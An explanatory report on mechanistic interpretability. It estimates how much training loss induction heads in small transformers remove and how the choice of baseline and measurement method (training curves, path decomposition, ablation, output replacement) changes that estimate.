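# How much training loss induction heads remove, and whether that explains why they form

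## Loss, simple predictors and the induction circuit

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that, at a token that has already occurred in the text, attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability that the same token comes next. In an example from *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, "James Bond" has appeared once, and at the next "James" the head raises the probability of "Bond". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data.

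*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described these heads in very small transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), they argued that induction heads might account for most of the improvement in models' predictions as a text gets longer, though they called their evidence for large models indirect.

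In a standard transformer, an induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer, so training has to produce two heads that work together. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the prediction error. The obvious explanation for the two-part circuit is that it removes a lot of error. Testing this explanation means finding out how much error induction heads remove beyond what simpler mechanisms already remove, at which tokens they remove it, and whether a reduction of that size explains why the circuit forms. The answer also bears on whether training neural networks tends to produce shallow computation rather than computation that needs several layers in sequence.

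### Loss in nats

The loss measures a model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 1.39 nats if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, whether it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.002. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 11.09 nats on every token.

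Training lowers the loss averaged over all tokens. Suppose a model assigns the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.02 at four successive positions. The losses are 0.69, 2.30, 0.11 and 3.91 nats, and the average is 1.75. Suppose also that the fourth token completes a repeated phrase, and an induction head raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.5. The loss at that position falls by 3.22 nats, which lowers the average by 0.80 nats per token, to 0.95, even though the losses at the other three positions are unchanged.

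That saving is the head's payoff, meaning the loss it removes, in nats per token, relative to a stated baseline. The payoff is much smaller when the baseline already predicts well. If a simpler mechanism had already given the fourth token a probability of 0.25, the same final prediction would save only 0.69 nats at that position, or 0.17 per token. The payoff can also be negative at particular positions. When a token recurs but its old continuation does not, the head moves probability to the wrong token. If this lowers the right token's probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the head adds 0.69 nats of loss at that position.

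### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts each position's vector into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Raising one token's logit therefore raises its probability and lowers the others'.

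Attention heads move information between positions. Each head does this with four learned matrices, which work in pairs. The first pair sets where the head attends. One matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, another turns the vector at each position so far into a key, and the dot product of query and key gives an attention score. A softmax over these scores yields weights. The second pair sets what the head writes. One matrix extracts a value from each position, the head averages the values according to the weights, and the last matrix, the output matrix, adds the result to the vector at the current position. With x(i) for the vector at position i and A(i, j) for the weight that position i puts on position j:

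- score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j))
- output(i) = W_O × the sum over j of A(i, j) W_V x(j)

A head's query and key determine only where it attends, while its value and output determine only what information it moves from the attended positions. This separation explains much of what a single head can and cannot do.

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with only attention layers. Standard transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. The descriptions below are exact for attention-only models but incomplete for standard transformers.

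### Predictors with no, one and two attention layers

A transformer with no attention layers computes its logits from the current token alone. The best it can do is act as a bigram predictor, reproducing how often each token follows the current one in the training data. For example, "Barack" raises the probability of "Obama" as the next token.

One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form A ... B then C, where B is the current token and A is any earlier token. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer model and found that its logits are the sum of a bigram term and one term for each head. Each head's term amounts to a huge table of skip-trigrams. For example, a head can raise the logit of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. Training fixes these rules in the weights, and the rules within one head cannot all be set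 independently.

A large share of the table's entries show copying, where A and C are the same token. The head attends back to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and makes that token more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were significantly copying, by a summary statistic they consider imperfect. Some entries come close to induction. The name "Ralph" is often a single token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. At a bare "R", some heads attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. A one-layer model therefore already gains something from repetition, and any estimate of how much loss induction heads remove has to exclude that gain. The one-layer model copies tokens where general statistics make a copy plausible, but it can't use what followed a token earlier in the same text.

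A second attention layer differs from the first through composition, in which a later head reads information that an earlier head put into the residual stream. Without composition, the second layer would only add more skip-trigram heads. An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries, keys or values. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the only substantial composition ran from a single first-layer head into the keys of some second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. (A software bug affected their diagram of composition strengths, and they later posted a corrected one.) Most other heads took no part in composition and behaved roughly like skip-trigram heads.

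Elhage and colleagues speculated that a couple of induction heads might outcompete the skip-trigram heads that could have taken their place, and that no other kind of composition does. This would explain why induction heads form by how much they reduce the loss, but they gave no figure for that reduction.

### The circuit on "Dursley"

The standard worked example comes from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* works through it with the name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name has already appeared once and the text has reached "Mrs Durs", the correct next token is "ley".

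1. In the first layer, at the original "ley", the previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about "urs" into the vector at "ley". That vector now encodes both the token itself and the fact that "urs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, at the new "urs", the induction head forms its query from the current token, "urs".
3. The induction head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the original "ley" encodes "urs". Query and key match, and the attention goes to "ley".
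4. The value at that position encodes "ley" itself. The head copies it forward and raises the logit of "ley".

Step 3 is K-composition, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output in its keys. Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the keys by one token. The query matches a copy of the current token stored one position after that token's earlier occurrence, at the token that should come next. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

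In the circuit above, the previous-token head attends mainly one place back at every position, whether or not any token repeats, and the matching happens in the second layer. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in the course chapter *Induction*, write that the previous-token head looks back to find where a token has appeared before, which does not describe this circuit.

One ordinary head cannot do the whole job. Olsson and colleagues explain in a short note that a head computes each attention score from the two positions it compares, so without help from an earlier head the score cannot depend on the token before one of them. Suppose the text contains "ley" twice, once after "urs" and once after "Brad" in "Bradley". At the new "urs", a first-layer head gives both copies of "ley" the same score, apart from any effect of their positions, because nothing at either copy records the token before it.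 Training can give the head a general preference for attending from "urs" to "ley", but that is a skip-trigram and does not help with a name the model has never seen. A single head can easily find the earlier "urs", but attending there does not help either, because the value encodes "urs" and the token to copy is the next one. The head cannot find that token by position alone, since the distance between two occurrences varies from text to text.

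That argument covers only ordinary attention heads. It doesn't apply to heads whose keys blend in the preceding token's key, which Olsson and colleagues built for an experiment. Two layers can also implement induction in more than one way. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit in which the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes its position forward, and the second head attends to the position after it. This variant works through the queries and still takes two heads in sequence.

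To check that the heads follow the rule rather than rely on familiar phrases, Elhage and colleagues ran them on random tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, though the statistics of English can't help there. Olsson and colleagues used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, shows prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one) and copying (it raises the logit of the token it attends to). The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the positions that prefix matching picks out. The wording in Olsson and colleagues could lead to an implementation error of two positions. They describe attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which literally means the token just before the earlier occurrence, but their next sentence makes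 clear that they mean the token just after it, which is the one induction predicts.

The four-step account only partly describes real induction heads, at least in the one small model that *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines. The experimenters fed the induction heads a different text, which raised the loss, and then restored only the routes that the four steps name. This recovered 35% of the rise. A broader account, in which queries and keys draw on the last three tokens and on several other first-layer heads, recovered 86%. Saanum (2025) likewise reports that some induction heads use the tokens before the repeated one to choose among its earlier continuations. The four steps therefore capture the basic mechanism, but a real induction head may remove a different amount of loss than the bare rule would.

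### The in-context learning score and the phase change

Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean that later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones, although the term also commonly means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Their in-context learning score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a context and the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily, but by the 50th token a model has enough text to tell the language and the type of document, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token context. Their formal definition subtracts the 50th token's loss from the 500th's, which usually makes the score negative, but other passages of the paper subtract the other way round. Here the score is the 50th token's loss minus the 500th's, so it is positive when the later token is easier to predict.

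The phase change is the short period early in training when heads with high prefix-matching scores appear and the in-context learning score jumps. The shared timing does not by itself show that one causes the other.

The score also doesn't measure how much loss induction heads remove, because it compares a model's loss at two positions rather than comparing the model with a baseline. For example, a model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th scores 0.3. A model with losses of 2.5 and 2.2 gets the same score, although its loss is half a nat lower at each position.

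## Choosing the baseline: what bigrams and skip-trigrams already predict

How much loss induction heads remove depends on the baseline. Suppose a trained two-layer model gives "ley" a probability of 0.8 the second time "Durs" appears. Its loss on "ley" is 4.38 nats lower than that of a bigram table that gives "ley" 0.01, but only 1.39 nats lower than that of a one-layer model that gives it 0.2.

The loss reduction from induction heads can be measured against four useful baselines: a bigram table counted from the corpus, a trained one-layer model, the two-layer model just before the phase change, and the fully trained two-layer model without its induction heads. Each comparison measures something different, and the resulting estimates can differ by a lot.

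### Four candidate baselines

The bigram table is the easiest baseline to compute. Anyone with the corpus can count how often each token follows each other token, and the result doesn't depend on a particular training run. Pairs that never occur in the corpus need a small nonzero probability, since a zero would make the loss infinite. The table has to come from the corpus or from a trained model with no attention layers. Removing the attention heads from a trained transformer doesn't produce the same table. In an attention-only model, this leaves the direct path from the current token to the logits, and Elhage and colleagues point out that in larger models this path only fills in bigram statistics that the other parts don't supply.

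Using a bigram baseline means attributing everything a model gains from context to induction heads. This is nearly correct for some artificial data. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyzes training on sequences in which the token that follows certain "trigger" tokens changes from one sequence to the next, while the other tokens follow fixed bigram statistics. It argues that a model learns the fixed statistics quickly, and that the remaining loss comes mainly from predictions after trigger tokens, which require context. In natural text, skip-trigrams also account for some of the gain from context.

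A trained one-layer model is a good baseline because it has already learned bigrams, skip-trigrams and crude copying. Comparing it with a two-layer model shows what the second layer adds, provided the two models match in other respects. For example, a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer should be compared with a one-layer model with 24 heads. Otherwise, the difference in loss will include the effect of 12 extra skip-trigram heads.

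The models should also match in whether they have MLP layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examines a one-layer model trained on simple stories, whose MLP layer multiplies pairs of its inputs. This layer adds to the model's skip-trigram predictions by combining the current token with an earlier token that a head has brought in. An attention-only model is therefore probably too weak a baseline for a two-layer model with MLP layers. Even with a well-matched one-layer baseline, the measured drop in loss includes gains from anything else two layers make possible. Those other gains matter little in the small model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, where induction was the only substantial use of composition, but they could matter a great deal in larger models.

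The two-layer model just before the phase change is the baseline from which gradient descent forms the circuit, so it bears most directly on why the circuit forms. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) divides the training of a two-layer attention-only model into stages. The model learns bigrams first, then longer fixed patterns (n-grams and skip n-grams), then previous-token heads, and only then induction heads. A checkpoint from just before the induction heads form already has a working previous-token head, so the loss reduction measured from it reflects only the second half of the circuit. Measuring from one stage earlier, before the previous-token head forms, captures the loss reduction from the whole circuit.

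A drop in loss measured from this baseline includes whatever else the model learns while its induction heads form. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the phase change ran from about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and they suggest that other mechanisms built from several heads may form in the same window. A one-layer model can at least correct for the ordinary improvement. Olsson and colleagues found that the loss curves of small deeper models first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change, so until then the two baselines have nearly the same average loss. Suppose that over the window the two-layer model's loss falls from 4.2 to 3.9 nats and the one-layer model's falls from 4.2 to 4.1. The two-layer model has then improved by 0.3 nats, which is 0.2 more than the one-layer model.

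Removing the induction heads from the finished model avoids this problem, because it leaves everything else unchanged. However, the rest of the model trained alongside those heads, and nothing in training made it keep a substitute for them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an experiment on an artificial task in which a model chooses between two labels in its context. The experimenters removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but kept their input to the second-layer heads. In the finished model, this lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the direct effect had helped lower the loss, perhaps because the heads were acting as skip-trigrams. If language models behave similarly, a finished model without its induction heads may predict worse than the same model did before it had any, and ablation would overstate how much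 loss the heads remove.

Ablation can also understate how much loss an induction head removes. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most *other* heads seemed to raise the in-context learning score. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general statistics or from the context, and that the context makes up for the statistics when those are lost. Suppose a token gets a probability of 0.1 with neither source, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.6 with both. Removing the induction head from the full model raises the loss on that token by 0.18 nats, but adding it to a model with neither source lowers the loss by 1.61 nats. Ablating only one of two induction heads that do the same job understates their value for the same reason, so an ablation should remove all such heads at once.

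The best baseline for explaining why the circuit forms is the model before the phase change, along with a matched one-layer model to isolate what needs a second layer. Ablation is better suited to measuring how much a finished model relies on its induction heads.

### What skip-trigrams can and cannot predict

Despite their simple form, skip-trigrams can capture punctuation conventions and facts about the world. In the story model of *Weight-based Decomposition*, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head belong to a single kind of rule, in which a verb such as "say" or "whisper" and then a comma or colon make a quotation mark more likely. Elhage and colleagues found rules that encode facts. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one rule makes "nes" more likely, the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

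Crude copying also predicts many of the tokens that induction predicts. Suppose a text is about the Dursleys and the Potters, and each surname is one token for simplicity. At "Mrs", a one-layer model can attend to any earlier surname and raise its probability, because surnames often follow "Mrs". If "Dursley" is the only surname so far, this may work nearly as well as an induction head. If both names have appeared but only "Dursley" has followed "Mrs", the one-layer model raises the probability of both, while an induction head raises that of "Dursley". The second layer's only advantage here is that it tells the two names apart. Its advantage is larger when general statistics make the repeated pair implausible, because crude copying then doesn't help.

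A skip-trigram head also makes systematic errors, because its attention from the current token B to an earlier token A depends on both tokens, while what it writes depends only on A. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a function of A, B and the next token C that must take the form f₁(A, B) × f₂(A, C), where neither factor depends on both B and C. In their example, "keep" can lead to "keep ... in mind" or "keep ... at bay". Suppose a head puts half of its attention on "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at", and full attention would add 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". All four combinations then gain 2, including "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". A gain of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as likely relative to tokens whose logits the head doesn't change.

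The bigram term can lower the probability of "bay" after "in", but this makes "bay" too unlikely after "in" when no "keep" came before. A second head can separate the two phrases, but that head could have learned other rules instead. Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often. They think the tradeoff is probably still good on balance, and they leave open how much the errors add to the loss.

A full table of skip-trigrams, whose entries could each be set independently, would not make these errors. But with a vocabulary of 65,536 it would need about 281 trillion entries, far too many to estimate reliably by counting, so the skip-trigram baseline is usually a trained one-layer model.

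### Why a one-layer model is not a set of skip-trigrams

A one-layer model can compute things that no sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams can, so describing it as such a sum is not mathematically exact. Because of the softmax over attention scores, a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others, so the effect of an earlier token depends on which other tokens are present. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a note, but their skip-trigram tables leave it out.

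A corpus of four equally common sentences shows the gap: "old key is lost", "old lock is found", "new key is found" and "new lock is lost". After "is", "lost" and "found" are equally likely given any one earlier word. Adding skip-trigrams together doesn't help. Each earlier word would contribute a fixed amount in favor of "lost", and the total would have to be positive for "old key" and "new lock" but negative for "old lock" and "new key". That is impossible because both pairs of totals contain the same contributions, so they have the same sum. The best prediction from bigrams and skip-trigrams is therefore 0.5 for each word, a loss of 0.69 nats.

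Two heads in a single layer can bring that loss close to zero. At "is", one head attends almost entirely to "new" if that word is present, and writes nothing. If "new" is absent, it attends to the noun and writes "lost" for "key" and "found" for "lock". The other head attends almost entirely to "old" if that word is present, and also writes nothing. If "old" is absent, it attends to the noun and writes "found" for "key" and "lost" for "lock".

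In natural text, a head could use the same effect to switch off its rules in documents where they don't apply, for example by attending strongly to programming keywords and writing nothing when it does. One-layer models also often have a few heads that attend mainly by position. Elhage and colleagues show one that attends to either the current token or the previous one, which gives the model access to fixed statistics about the last two tokens.

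A list of skip-trigrams read off the weights is therefore not a safe substitute for the one-layer model as a baseline. Measuring against the list could credit the second layer with loss reduction that one layer already achieves. Running the trained one-layer model avoids this problem because its loss reflects the combined effect of all its heads. The objection does not show that one layer can perform induction on arbitrary tokens, which is a matter for separate proofs.

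### Frequency and reliability

The loss that induction heads remove also depends on the frequency and reliability of repetition in the text. Frequency is the share of positions whose current token has already occurred in the context. Such a position is a hit if the next token is the one that followed last time, and a miss otherwise. Reliability is the share of these repeated-token positions that are hits.

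The terms frequency and reliability come from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), which illustrates them with the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Among these four, A is again followed by B and E by F, but B is now followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F. Two of the four repeats are therefore followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. When accounting for loss, it is better to leave out the final F, because there is no next token to predict. The frequency is then 3/9 and the reliability 2/3. The difference between the two ways of counting shrinks as sequences get longer.

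Aoyama and colleagues also count a repeat as successful if the next token matches any earlier continuation, not just the latest. In A B A C A B, the third A is followed by B, which also followed the first A, while C followed the second. They would count this as a success, but it is a miss under the definition used here. Neither count is wrong, because a real induction head can spread its attention over several earlier continuations, but anyone who reports a reliability should say which count they used.

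The numbers also depend on the context length and the tokenizer. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, and Aoyama and colleagues note that splitting words into pieces inflates their number. Many of these pairs are of no use to an induction head. For example, if a token is always the first half of the same word, its reliability is 1, but a bigram table already predicts the second half.

### The largest payoff of a copying correction

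A short formula combines frequency and reliability with the baseline. Its derivation is original to this report.

Let f be the frequency and r the reliability, and let p be the probability that the baseline gives to the earlier continuation. A copying correction changes that probability from p to some value q. It multiplies the probabilities of all other tokens by (1 − q)/(1 − p), so that the total stays at one. An induction head that only adds to one token's logit has exactly this effect. The correction saves ln(q/p) at a hit and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) at a miss. The saving at a miss is negative when q is larger than p, so it is really a cost. The average saving over positions with a repeated token is

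- r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The derivative with respect to q is r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = r. The best correction is therefore a calibrated one, meaning that it gives the earlier continuation exactly the probability with which it recurs. Positions without a repeated token save nothing, which gives

- largest payoff = f × KL(r‖p)
- KL(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

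KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the extra loss from predicting p when the true rate is r. The formula assumes that r and p are the same at every position with a repeated token, and that the baseline gives the other tokens the right probabilities relative to one another.

If f = 0.5, r = 0.3 and p = 0.05, a hit lowers the loss by 1.79 nats and a miss raises it by 0.31. With three hits for every seven misses, the average reduction is 0.32 nats per repeated token. Half of all positions have a repeated token, so the reduction averaged over all positions is about 0.16 nats per token.

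Now suppose the baseline already gives the earlier continuation a probability of 0.25, as crude copying might. A hit then lowers the loss by only 0.18 nats, a miss raises it by 0.07 nats, and the net reduction falls to 0.003 nats per token. This is about a fiftieth of the earlier figure, although the text and the final prediction are the same.

The largest payoff in nats per token, for a frequency of 0.5, is:

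| Reliability r | Baseline p = 0.05 | Baseline p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 0.48 |

The possible loss reduction is proportional to frequency, so halving f halves every entry. It rises faster than linearly with reliability when r is above p, because higher reliability brings more hits and also justifies a larger correction at each one. Doubling r from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the reduction by about 3.5 when p is 0.05, and by more than 40 when p is 0.25. Two texts with the same number of hits can therefore allow different reductions. With p at 0.05, a frequency of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.3 allow 0.19 nats per token, while a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.6 allow 0.34. Experiments that vary frequency and reliability separately can test whether this difference affects the formation of induction heads.

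If r is below p, the formula still gives a positive number, but the gain comes from making the earlier continuation *less* likely, so a mechanism that only copies cannot produce this gain.

An actual head can remove much less loss than the maximum if it gives the copied token too much probability. In the example with r = 0.3 and p = 0.05, a head that always raised the probability of the earlier continuation to 0.9 would add 0.35 nats per token to the loss, instead of removing the maximum of 0.16.

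A head can also exceed the figure, because r and p vary from token to token in real text. Suppose half of the repeated tokens are parts of unusual names, with r = 0.5 and p = 0.01, and the other half are common words, with r = 0.1 and p = 0.09. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05, so the formula again gives 0.16. A head that made the right correction for each group would reduce loss by 0.40 nats per token, nearly all of it on the names. A head that added the same amount to the logit in both groups would reduce it by at most 0.18.

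In the extreme case where the baseline assigns earlier continuations the right probability on average, the formula gives zero, even though a head could still reduce the loss a lot by telling the positions apart. Applying the formula separately to groups of similar positions and adding up the results is therefore safer.

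## Measuring how much loss the heads remove

The formula based on frequency and reliability gives the most loss that a uniform copying correction could remove. To measure how much trained heads actually remove, researchers have compared loss curves during training, split a model's loss among the paths through it, removed heads, and replaced heads' outputs. These methods measure slightly different things, and the errors in each can be as large as the effect itself.

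### Comparing training curves

A language model's loss usually falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the loss briefly falls faster again once, during the phase change, which leaves a visible bump in the curve. One-layer models, which don't form induction heads, have no bump.

The curve averages loss over many thousands of tokens, so the bump reflects a widespread change. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would have only a microscopic effect on the same curve. They also checked that the bump doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay. But apart from some small models trained on a different dataset, all their models saw the same tokens in the same order, so the bump's shared timing across models is weaker evidence than it looks.

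The change in nats is the two-layer model's improvement over the phase change minus the improvement of a matched one-layer model. Both models should run on the same held-out text, because losses vary widely from token to token. If the losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two such averages from separate samples has a standard error of about 0.04 nats. A true difference of 0.1 nats could easily be measured as 0.03 or 0.17. When both models run on the same tokens, much of this variation cancels. If the token-by-token differences between the models have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.01 nats.

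The result also depends on which checkpoints mark the start and the end. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives boundaries for a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. It places them where the curve of the local learning coefficient flattens out, rather than basing them on the loss. This coefficient is roughly a count of the parameters that matter near the model's current weights.

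| Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Bigram statistics |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs that Hoogland and colleagues compared. The boundaries between these stages are not clearly visible on their test loss curve. The drop in test loss for each stage is the difference between the curve's values at the steps in the table.

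More than one mechanism contributes to the drop in each stage. In the second stage, some first-layer heads already pay more attention to the previous token, and the heads that will form the circuit begin to compose. The previous-token heads keep improving while the induction heads form. Hoogland and colleagues think the early preparation comes before any measurable change in the model's outputs, so the drop from step 6,500 to step 17,000 probably captures most of what the circuit as a whole contributes. That drop also includes the effect of whatever else the model learned over those 10,500 steps, so it needs the same one-layer correction.

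The model at step 900 is a poor substitute for a bigram table. Hoogland and colleagues measure how close the model comes to the table by computing the loss it would have if the next token were drawn from the table's probabilities. This loss is lowest near step 900, but even there it is 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. A model that used only the current token and had this gap would also have a loss 0.3 nats above the table's on real text. An estimate of how much loss context removes, measured from this checkpoint, could therefore include 0.3 nats that better bigram statistics would have removed.

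### Splitting the loss by path

The loss reduction can also be measured in a fully trained model. In an attention-only transformer, information can reach the logits directly from the current token, through one head, or through two heads in sequence, with the second head copying what the first one wrote. The last of these paths involves V-composition, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output in its values.

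Elhage and colleagues measured how much each kind of path lowers the loss with a procedure they call term importance analysis. For a two-layer model it takes four runs on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all its attention weights.
2. Run it again with the saved weights. Save each head's output, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
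3. Run it again with the same weights. Save each head's new output, but add the output from step 2 to the residual stream. The logits now also include every path through a single head. Record the loss.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs from step 3. This brings in the paths through two heads, so the model is complete again. Record the loss.

If the three losses were 6.0, 4.3 and 4.2 nats, the single-head paths would remove 1.7 nats and the two-head paths 0.1. Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head paths had a fairly small effect in the model they analyzed. After splitting the single-head paths by layer, they concluded that they should focus on the second-layer heads.

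Induction depends on composition, though this result could suggest otherwise. The procedure misses this dependence because it freezes the attention weights. Step 1 saves these weights while the previous-token head is working normally. In step 2, an induction head at the second "urs" receives nothing from the first layer but still attends to "ley", because it reuses the saved weights. It then copies "ley" from the token's own encoding, and step 3 adds the result to the residual stream. The analysis therefore attributes the whole gain to the second-layer head and none of it to the previous-token head that made the right attention possible. Elhage and colleagues say that their result rules out only V-composition as important.

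The figure for second-layer heads therefore combines the effect of induction heads with that of the skip-trigram heads in the same layer, which outnumber them in many small models. The split between layers also depends on which layer is added first. Suppose the loss is 6.0 nats with the direct path alone, 5.4 with the first-layer heads added, 4.5 with only the second-layer heads added, and 4.3 with both. The second-layer heads then remove 1.5 nats if they are added first and 1.1 if they are added last. Both numbers are correct, so a report of such a split should give the order.

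Elhage and colleagues mention that variants of their procedure could isolate K-composition. One option is to compute the induction heads' keys without the previous-token head's output and leave the rest of the model intact. The rise in loss then measures how much this connection contributes.

This measurement can overstate how much loss the heads remove, because an induction head without its usual keys still produces output. It may attend to irrelevant tokens and copy them, which can make predictions worse than having no induction head. For example, if cutting the connection raises the loss from 4.00 to 4.25 nats, but removing the induction heads entirely raises it only to 4.15, then 0.10 of the 0.25 nats comes from heads that now copy the wrong tokens. Comparing the two results shows how large this error is.

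### Removing the heads

Before ablating induction heads, researchers have to identify them, usually by their prefix-matching scores. Hoogland and colleagues describe this score as the attention from the second occurrence of a token to the first. A head that attends there finds repeats, but it attends one position too early to copy the token that came next. Anyone who implements the description literally could therefore remove the wrong heads.

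Olsson and colleagues removed heads from their small models one at a time by zeroing each head's contribution to the residual stream. They tested each altered model on 10,000 stretches of text and repeated this for checkpoints throughout training, for a total of more than 50,000 ablations.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish two ways of removing a head. A full ablation removes all of its effects. A pattern-preserving ablation, which they used for their main results, keeps later heads' attention weights as they were in the intact model. The choice makes no difference for an induction head in the last layer, where induction heads form in their small attention-only models, because no later head uses its output. But it matters a great deal for a previous-token head, whose role in induction is to direct a later head's attention. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves that attention in place, so the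 previous-token head can look almost useless even if induction would fail without it.

In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to be due to the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence strong for these models, but only suggestive for small models with MLP layers.

"Almost all in-context learning" refers to the in-context learning score, not the average loss, so removing most other heads could raise the score without improving the model's predictions. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th. Its score is the difference, 0.4. Removing a skip-trigram head might raise these losses to 4.3 and 3.8, with less damage at the later position because the induction heads have more text to copy from. The model is then worse at both positions, but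 its score rises to 0.5. An experiment to measure how much loss the heads remove should therefore report the average loss over all positions.

Olsson and colleagues also checked whether removing a head undoes the phase change. They recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change, and how it changed when they removed a head. For induction heads, the two changes tended to go in opposite directions.

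In an example with three tokens, the phase change might alter the losses by −2, −1 and +0.5 nats, and an ablation might alter them by +1.5, +0.8 and −0.3. Multiplying the two changes for each token and summing the products gives −3.95. Dividing by the sum of the squared phase-change values, 5.25, gives −0.75, so the ablation reverses about 75% of the phase change. (Olsson and colleagues scale the result differently, so their figure is not a share of the phase change.) This measure gives extra weight to tokens whose loss changed a lot in the phase change. Measured by average loss, the phase change lowers the loss by 0.83 nats and the ablation raises it by 0.67, a reversal of 80%.

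Because induction takes at least two heads, removing them in different combinations is more informative than removing only one part of the circuit. This requires full ablations. The following losses are invented for illustration:

| Heads removed | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|
| None | 4.00 |
| Induction heads | 4.15 |
| Previous-token head | 4.18 |
| Both | 4.20 |

Here, removing the induction heads raises the loss by 0.15 nats if the previous-token head is present, but by only 0.02 if it is already gone. The 0.13-nat difference depends on having both parts. Even without any induction heads, the previous-token head lowers the loss by 0.05 nats, perhaps by helping to predict common three-token sequences. If the two parts were substitutes, removing both would raise the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone.

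### Replacing the heads' output

Setting a head's output to zero can add loss that has nothing to do with induction. The head may write some constant amount at every position, and the rest of the model adapts to this during training. Zeroing the output removes that constant part as well.

Replacing a head's output with its output on an unrelated text keeps the part that is constant across texts, but it can also push the prediction toward a token from the other text. If this adds 4 to the logit of a wrong token that had a probability of 0.01, the loss on the right token rises by 0.43 nats. Using the head's average output over many texts largely avoids both losing the constant part and favoring a wrong token.

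Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the four-step account of induction in its causal scrubbing experiments. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers, and two induction heads. Replacing the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss on a selected set of positions from 0.160 to 0.213.

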